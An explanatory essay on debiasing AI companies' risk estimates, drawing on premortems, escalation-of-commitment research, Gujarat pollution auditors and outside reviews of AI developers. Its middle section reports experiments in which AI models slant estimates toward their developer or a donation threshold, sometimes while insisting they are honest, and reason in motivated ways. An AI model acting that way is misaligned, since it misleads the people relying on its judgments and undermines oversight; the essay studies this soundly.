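Suppose an AI team has built a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The team's managers ask how likely the filter is to fail within a year, meaning that it stops blocking most such requests from at least one user outside the company. The team thinks of one possible cause, a new way of disguising requests, and answers 5 percent.

The team then does a premortem and finds three more causes. An update could accidentally switch the filter off (4 percent), users could split a request into harmless-looking parts (3 percent), or someone could steal the account of a tester who is exempt from the filter (2 percent). If the four causes are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 86.7 percent, so the estimate rises to 13.3 percent.

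The premortem added causes to the list, but the team still had to guess how likely each one was. If commitment led the team to halve all four probabilities, the true risk is 25 percent. The estimate is also too low if everyone overlooked the same cause.

Next, the team looks up 20 earlier filters and finds that six, or 30 percent, failed within a year. The team thinks its new filter is better. If it assumes the improvement halves the odds of failure, its estimate is 17.6 percent, and if it assumes the odds fall to a quarter, its estimate is 9.7 percent. Past cases gave the team a less flattering starting point, but its opinion of its own work still affects the estimate. The record is also short, so even if the 20 filters are a fair sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 12 to 54 percent.

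Neither practice helps the team estimate how much harm a failure would do. Suppose the team adopts the 17.6 percent figure and guesses that one failure in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then about 0.018 percent, but it would be ten times higher if the true figure were one in 100. Nobody has a record of such catastrophes to check the guess against, so any bias in it would remain after the team had corrected the rest of the estimate.

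### Asking an AI model instead

Experiments published in 2026 found that an AI model's judgments can favour the model's developer, reflect its instructions or depend on what it already treats as likely. Asking a model for a risk estimate may therefore not avoid bias, even though a model has no career or shares to protect. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report already includes an assessment by Claude.

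Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked six models for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. In most versions of the question, the user mentioned that they were thinking of investing in a particular AI company, for which a lower chance of a burst was better news. The question had three wordings, each used with one of six companies or none, and each model answered each of the 21 versions 1,000 times.

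The company's identity could arguably matter to the answer, because an investor may want to know about that company. In a second test, the user therefore asked for the chance that any company would reach artificial general intelligence by 2035 using large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. The user also quoted a social media post that criticised these models and tagged an AI company. A higher chance was better news for companies that rely on the models.

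The table shows how far each model's average answer moved in favour of its own developer, compared with its answers about the other five companies. Negative numbers mean the answer moved against the developer. Some figures are averages calculated from the published results for each wording.

| Model and developer | Bubble question | General intelligence question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |
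| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | 6.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI | −0.1 points | −0.2 points |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI | 0.1 points | −0.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google | −1.2 points | −3.9 points |

On the bubble question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest without saying whether it had affected the number. Bias could also influence the choice of evidence. When a user asked for research to help decide between two jobs, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50 percent of its answers if Anthropic had offered the duller job, and in 15 percent if the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

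Betley and colleagues developed most of these tests on Claude models and warn against using them to rank companies. A model could also pass because it has no preference for its developer, and might still show bias on a subject where it does have one.

They also tested remedies on a different task, in which models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that an answer on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. In one example, where an estimate below 40 million would trigger the donation, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest. Adding the instruction "Don't give a biased answer" reduced the bias in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7.

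Hiding the biasing information worked better. Coding agents graded answers that all came from the same model but were labeled with the names of different models, and they favored answers labeled with the names of more capable ones. A general request for a fair assessment removed this preference in the Claude agent but not in OpenAI's. When told to load only the questions and answers, both agents graded without bias.

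A model can also become more lenient because of the goal its user sets. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models in the role of a financial assistant at an imaginary manufacturer. Each prompt described one of three possible dangers. In one, workplace safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a company expert offered a reassuring explanation. The prompt either set no overall goal, told the model to maximise profit while warning against both needless alarms and missed problems, or gave a similar instruction that spelled out the costs of each mistake. Each model answered each of the nine versions 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

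The basic profit instruction raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent, and models rated the same danger as less severe. More than 99 percent of their written reasoning still acknowledged the risk. So's interpretation is that motivated reasoning changed what the models perceived. But the experiment recorded only what the models wrote, and a model might have assumed that a profit-minded company wanted to reserve high ratings for worse problems.

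In a further 3,240 trials with four models, So removed the warning about needless alarms and varied the goal. Telling models to maximise profit made dismissive answers 8.3 points more common, while a safety-only goal had almost no effect. When the goal included both profit and safety, the increase was 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance. The original effect exceeded 15 points in OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini but was close to zero in Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. Most of the cases had no clearly correct answer, so some models may have been too cautious without the instruction.

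*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested four AI agents in 1,800 runs on artificial medical records, election results and military forecasts with known answers. Yang varied the labels on the same numbers. For example, the agents judged whether an exposure caused throat cancer when it was labelled as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or simply "X". Asked separately beforehand, all four had rated alcohol as the most likely cause and the vaccine as the least likely.

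The data contained a real harmful effect. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, found it in every run about alcohol but in only 12 percent of the runs about the vaccine. When Yang explained more clearly which effect to measure and which records came from after the exposure, the vaccine figure rose to 46 percent, narrowing the gap between the two labels from 88 to 54 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent, and its yes-or-no conclusions hardly changed with the label in two of the three subjects.

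Someone with good reason to think that a vaccine is safe can reasonably require stronger evidence to conclude that it causes cancer. To look for motivated reasoning, Yang made a second set of medical data in which the exposure was harmless. One analytical error hid the harm in the first set and created false signs of harm in the second. GLM-5.2 made this error in its final answer more often for the vaccine in the first set (72 percent, against 40 for alcohol) and more often for alcohol in the second (20 percent, against none for the vaccine). It therefore tended to use the faulty method when that method gave the expected result. Not every agent showed this reversal, and Yang calls the evidence suggestive.

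These studies did not ask models to judge a developer's risk report, and the models had not made a commitment like a founder's. But they show that replacing a person with a model is not enough to remove bias. A company can still check a model more thoroughly than a person, because it can submit the same risk report thousands of times with different developers' names, while a human reviewer would remember the first version.

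### Which practices have the best evidence

The ranking below gives the most weight to trials that compared judgments with real outcomes, then to trials that measured whether people made better decisions or used evidence more fairly. It leaves out AI models because the 2026 experiments tested the models' biases, not whether the models improved a team's estimates.

| Practice, strongest evidence first | What improved | Tried on a risk with no past record? |
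|---|---|---|
| Internal prediction markets | Accuracy of forecasts at real companies | No, because bets need an outcome |
| Comparison with past projects | Some estimates of cost and of rocket failures | No, because it needs similar cases |
| Bias training | Choices in a case modelled on Challenger | No |
| Considering the opposite | Fairness in weighing evidence | No |
| Devil's advocates | Decisions in laboratory tasks | No |
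| Premortems | Number of plausible risks found | Partly, in the search for rare torpedo problems |

The two practices with the best evidence depend on past cases or future outcomes, which aren't available for an estimate of human extinction. Premortems need neither, but the evidence for them is weaker. They may help a team find a danger it had missed without helping it judge how likely that danger is.

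Researchers could still test these practices on committed people by having them forecast events whose outcomes will be known sooner. Before running a set of safety tests, an AI company could ask its staff to estimate the chance that a new model will fail each test. Half of the staff, chosen at random, would first consider the opposite or do a premortem. Comparing the estimates with the test results would show which group was better calibrated. Staff could make the same forecasts for a rival's model. If they were more optimistic about their own company's model, the company could check whether the practice narrowed the gap.

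## Trials of stopping rules, new decision makers and independent assessors

Premortems and similar exercises leave a decision with the people who started the project. A company can also set stopping rules in advance, give the decision to someone new, change what its managers are accountable for, or bring in an assessor it does not control. Researchers have mostly tested stopping rules and new decision makers by measuring whether people persist with a failing project. Independent assessors have been tested more rigorously, because researchers in India could check whether their reports were true.

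### Rules fixed in advance

A stopping rule specifies in advance what result would end a project. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw used a business exercise to compare several remedies for escalation. Participants put less money into a failing product if they had minimum targets and knew that missing them would mean a change of policy.

Stopping rules that managers write for themselves may not be enough to make them drop failing projects. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to drop a failing new product, and found a strong tendency to carry on. They then tested five decision aids. Giving executives better information made little difference, as did having them commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. Having them commit at launch to a ready-made rule worked better,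 and giving the decision to someone new worked slightly better still, but none of the aids removed the bias completely.

A manager can defeat a self-written rule by setting an easy target at the start or by overriding the rule later. A ready-made rule prevents only the easy target. AI companies' safety frameworks resemble self-written rules, which did little to help the executives. But the frameworks are public, and breaking one could have worse consequences for a company than overriding a rule had for an executive in an experiment.

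A company can also get around a rule without changing it. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model if its safeguards fail in more than 5 of 100 tests. If the true failure rate is 8 percent, the model will still pass by luck about 18 percent of the time. If the developer makes changes that have no real effect and runs the tests up to three times, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 45 percent. To prevent this, the rule has to limit the number of attempts. A strict rule will also block some acceptable models, since a model with an acceptable failure rate of 4 percent would fail a single round about 21 percent of the time.

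Many companies build stopping rules into a stage-gate process, in which a project must pass a review at each stage to get money for the next. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied the former phone maker Sony Ericsson and found three reasons why projects escalated despite these reviews. Early on, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly prove a business case wrong. Later, when reviewers could have checked the case, people were concentrating on finishing the project and seldom updated the case. If someone did revise it downwards, the project got more attention within the company, which appeared to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern at a second company.

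The first two problems could easily arise at an AI developer. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and by the time tests can reveal its abilities, the company has paid for the training and wants to release the product. The third is more surprising, since a warning should help. Attention may bring a troubled project new supporters and resources, or the projects that attract attention may be the ones the company was already least willing to lose.

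### Handing the decision to someone else

Staw and Ross recommended in 1987 that companies replace managers midway through a project or have different people make the first and later decisions. They also advised companies to reassure a competent manager that a failed decision had been reasonable at the time, so that the manager would feel less need to rescue it. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested both ideas on 123 employees of an international engineering firm who had managerial experience.

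Each employee imagined running a division that had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had set aside to win a sale. The customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. The researchers told half of the employees that they had approved the spending themselves and the other half that a predecessor had. They also described the handling of the money as either good or poor judgment. The employees could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of getting the $100,000 back. Spending the $40,000 was a bad bet, because that chance was worth only $20,000 on average.

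The researchers then asked for the lowest chance of success at which each employee would spend the money.

| | Employee approved the spending | Predecessor approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Continued after praise | 21 of 31 (68%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Continued after criticism | 9 of 29 (31%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Lowest acceptable chance, after praise | 29% | 41% |
| Lowest acceptable chance, after criticism | 49% | 40% |

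New decision makers continued less often than the original managers only when the company had praised the original decision. After criticism they continued more often, though chance could explain that difference. Praise made the managers who had approved the original spending see less risk in spending more and become more willing to do it, the opposite of what Staw and Ross wanted from reassurance. Neither praise nor criticism significantly changed how risky further spending looked to the new decision makers.

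Responsibility therefore mattered mainly because it made people's view of the risk depend on what others thought of their judgment. If the same is true at an AI company, praising a team for how it handled an accident could lower the team's estimate of the danger of continuing.

Barton and colleagues concluded that companies should keep the original managers and describe disappointing results in negative terms, but the last two rows of the table are a reason to prefer successors. The bet breaks even at a 40 percent chance of success. Successors set the minimum chance they would accept almost exactly there whichever feedback they got, while the original managers set theirs too low after praise and too high after criticism. However, these averages leave out 18 people who gave no figure, 14 of whom would have continued whatever the odds, and 45 percent of successors took the bad bet they were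 offered. The researchers also described the choices as possible gains after praise and as losses after criticism, so the feedback may not account for the whole effect.

Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, used a real task instead of an imaginary company. Students tried to circle a target percentage of the letter "a" in a passage within a minute. Some set their own target, others were given one, and a third group took over from someone who had missed theirs. All three groups then planned how to divide two more minutes between the old target and a new task. On average, students who had set their own target planned to spend 71 percent of the time on it, compared with 60 percent for those who were given one and 51 percent for those who took over from someone else. Only the difference between those who set their own target and those who took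 over was statistically significant.

The successors' answers also varied about half as much as the other groups', which suggests that many of them split the time evenly because they had no strong preference. Progress from the first minute carried over, so continuing could have been a sensible way to earn the reward. The students who set their own targets persisted more, but the experiment does not show that they persisted too long.

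### Successors who inherit the bias

A successor can feel obliged to defend a predecessor's choice. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who inherited 16,000 American troops in Vietnam from John F. Kennedy and had 537,000 there near the end of his presidency. The paper reports three experiments in which students took over a failing decision from someone else.

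| How the researchers created a connection | Students | Extra investment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the first manager's thoughts while choosing a division | 55 | 0.58 |
| Imagining a day in the life of a manager who hired a poor employee | 54 | 0.59 |
| Writing about a time they worked with others | 33 | 0.96 |

In each case, the comparison group did a similar task that created less of a connection. Students in the third experiment also felt worse about themselves after seeing the predecessor's bad result, which fits Staw's self-justification theory. All three experiments used economics-style decisions about sunk costs or their equivalent, and the students in the third were economics majors, who had presumably learned to ignore such costs. But the experiments were small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect in the first runs from about 0.04 to 1.1 standard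 deviations, so the effect could be negligible or large.

Successors may also inherit the bias without any sense of connection, just by sharing the original manager's opinion of the project. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) distinguishes three reasons why managers might keep a failing product. Those who launched it might see the bad news clearly and carry on anyway, or their involvement might lead them to misread the news. Managers might also misread the news because they already believed the product was good, whether or not they had launched it. An experiment with managers varied both involvement in the launch and initial beliefs. It found that misreading due to earlier beliefs was the driving force and that involvement was not necessary. This fits Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' finding that people who inherit a project they prefer reinvest as much as those who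 chose it.

To measure this bias, Biyalogorsky and colleagues modelled how a manager updates a belief about one feature of a product, such as its market share. In words, the model is:

updated belief = a × new evidence + b × old belief about the same feature + c × overall opinion of the product

The weights a and b should reflect how reliable the new evidence and the old belief are. The weight c should be zero, because liking the product overall is not further evidence about its market share. If c is positive, the manager's general opinion of the product is biasing the market share estimate.

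Suppose an evaluator at an AI company estimated that a safeguard failed 4 percent of the time, and new tests found a failure rate of 10 percent. If the estimate and the tests are equally reliable, the evaluator should move to 7 percent. An evaluator who thinks well of the model might settle on 5 percent instead. A replacement who had read the same enthusiastic reports could make the same mistake, so a replacement who had not yet formed an opinion of the model would help more.

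It is also unclear how long a handover helps. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested handovers in two experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment*. According to the summary that FORRT quotes, the first did not find "evidence of temporal stability". Research on teams is more encouraging. *The Effects Of Leadership Change On Team Escalation Of Commitment* (2018) reports two studies in which a new leader helped a team abandon outdated plans. Similarly, California's banks recognised more bad loans after senior managers left.

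### Answering for reasoning or for results

Psychologists distinguish between holding managers accountable for a decision's results (outcome accountability) and for how they made it (process accountability). In one experiment described by RSM, a Dutch business school, researchers judged some participants only on how close their investment came to the best possible amount. Others had to justify their decision in writing and were judged on the quality of their reasoning.

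Someone who will be judged on results has a reason to keep a failing project alive, because stopping makes the failure final. Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that people put less into a failing project when they were judged on how they made decisions (process accountability), and tended to put in more when they were judged on results (outcome accountability). A later close replication found no effect of either kind of accountability. A second attempt, with stronger pressure and more participants, also found none.

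In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to explain themselves makes people think more self-critically only if they learn of this requirement before forming an opinion. The audience must also be well informed, care about accuracy and sound reasoning, and hold views that they do not know. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend their decision instead. An AI company that writes its risk report after choosing a release date will therefore tend to use the report to defend that date.

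*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgments when each piece of evidence counted separately. The advantage disappeared in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece of evidence depended on another. Evidence about AI risk is often interdependent in this way. For example, a model's skill at hacking matters more if it can also tell when someone is watching.

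*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reviews earlier warnings that judging people by results makes them anxious and harms their decisions. It then reports a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters, in which those held accountable for their accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The forecasters could learn from frequent results, and a wrong forecast did not commit them to an expensive project. AI companies could hold their evaluators accountable for the accuracy of forecasts about test results and minor incidents, but not for the accuracy of extinction estimates.

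Social approval can also work against these remedies. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022), in *Staying the course*, found that people place more trust in decision makers who escalate their commitment than in those who do not. Decision makers were just as likely to escalate in private as in public, and the researchers suggest that they may have already absorbed others' expectations before deciding. A secret vote on whether to release a model might therefore not make a developer's leaders more willing to stop.

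### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for independent assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing customers. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test whether a different arrangement would produce more accurate reports.

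They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so their income did not depend on pleasing the plant.
3. Other technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
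4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate when compared with these re-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in their smoke. The true share was 59 percent, according to independent measurements. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it did not.

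Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system just attracted more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters cut the most. Better reports could have this effect because the regulator could punish violations, even by shutting a plant down.

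The researchers introduced all the parts of the reform together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might achieve little if the plant still paid its auditor, and re-checks might be enough without payment from a central pool. A company that copied only the cheapest part could not expect the same result.

Many of the false reports were probably deliberate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that independence gets people to report what they know than that it corrects sincere bias. Re-checks can catch both deliberate misreporting and sincere bias, however, because they compare a report with a fresh measurement.

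In the Gujarat method, a second team measures a chimney's smoke again. No one can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the method is better suited to checking the evidence behind a risk estimate than the estimate itself. For example, independent staff could repeat a random sample of a developer's safety tests and count how often a safeguard failed.

### Sponsored trials and disclosed conflicts

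Medicine has a longer record of companies paying for studies of their own products. In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published an analysis by Andreas Lundh and colleagues that drew on 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 27 percent more often and reached favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would.

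Poor technique does not seem to be the reason, because the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard quality checks and did better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But a manufacturer can compare its drug with a weak alternative, choose a favourable dose, or leave disappointing results unpublished. There may also be a selection effect, if manufacturers pay mainly for trials of drugs that are likely to work. An AI company similarly chooses many of the tests that go into its risk report, so an outsider who confirms that staff ran each test properly could still miss a one-sided choice of tests.

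People often respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in 2005 by having people guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from people who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

Advisers with no conflict suggested an average of $16.48. Those with a secret conflict suggested $20.16, and those whose conflict the researchers disclosed suggested $24.16. The guessers discounted advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have felt that the disclosure entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have raised their figures because they expected the guessers to lower them.

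Disclosure works better when it persuades people to avoid a conflict of interest. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to decline it if they would have to disclose it. Anthropic's view that outside evaluators should not own its shares is also meant to avoid a conflict. But an AI company cannot give up its own interest in selling the model it is assessing, and even if it states that interest openly, readers of its risk report can't tell how much to correct for it.

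### How AI companies' reviews compare

The table compares the two arrangements in Gujarat with METR's reviews of Anthropic, which are among the most detailed outside reviews of an AI company.

| Feature | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer? | The plant | Chance | Anthropic, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request reviews and approve reviewers |
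| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | In the November 2026 assessment, nobody, but METR had free use of Anthropic's models |
| Who checks the reviewer? | Rarely anyone | Technical staff, at a random sample of plants | No routine second reviewer with the same access |
| Who may redact? | The regulator receives the readings | The regulator receives the readings | Anthropic, to varying degrees |
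| Who can act on a bad result? | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic decides; METR cannot stop a release |

METR avoids the worst feature of the old system because its income does not come from a fee that Anthropic sets. It still depends on Anthropic for confidential evidence, and a central funding pool would not change that unless the pool or a law also guaranteed access to that evidence.

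Randomly assigning reviewers would be harder for AI than for pollution because far fewer groups have the skills. But even with only three qualified groups, random assignment would prevent a developer from choosing the one it expected to be most lenient. The developers could all pay into a fund, and an outside body could draw the reviewer by lot. Another group with the same confidential access could then repeat part of the work, which would be especially useful where a developer has redacted the evidence.

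The other remedies are also incomplete at AI companies. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 under its own rule rather than a ready-made one from someone else. A new decision maker would have had no part in training Astra and would have judged the risk before hearing the team's view. Process accountability would also have required that person to know from the start that informed outsiders would examine their reasoning.

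Outside assessors may know too little, which is a serious problem for an overall risk estimate. METR, for example, underestimated how much AI research would speed up until it saw Anthropic's internal data. But assessors can catch errors without knowing everything that staff know. The auditors in Gujarat presumably understood each plant's machinery less well than its engineers did, but they could still measure its smoke. Developers can also supply the evidence and leave the judgment to someone else.

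Independence can also slow work down. METR had eleven weeks of access for its study of the pace of research at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that it might be critically dangerous. If OpenAI had waited for an eleven-week review starting at the time of the warning, it would have released Astra about seven weeks later than it did. A narrower review can be much quicker. METR had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1, for example. Reviewers could also begin while a model is still in training. Delay also puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors face the same requirement.

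Assessors with the power to stop a release might be too cautious. The public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster, but might never learn that a model the assessors blocked was safe. In the experiment by Barton and colleagues, managers who had been criticised for a failure required a 49 percent chance of success before taking a bet that broke even at 40 percent. Anyone who re-checks the assessors' decisions would therefore need to count false alarms as well as missed dangers.
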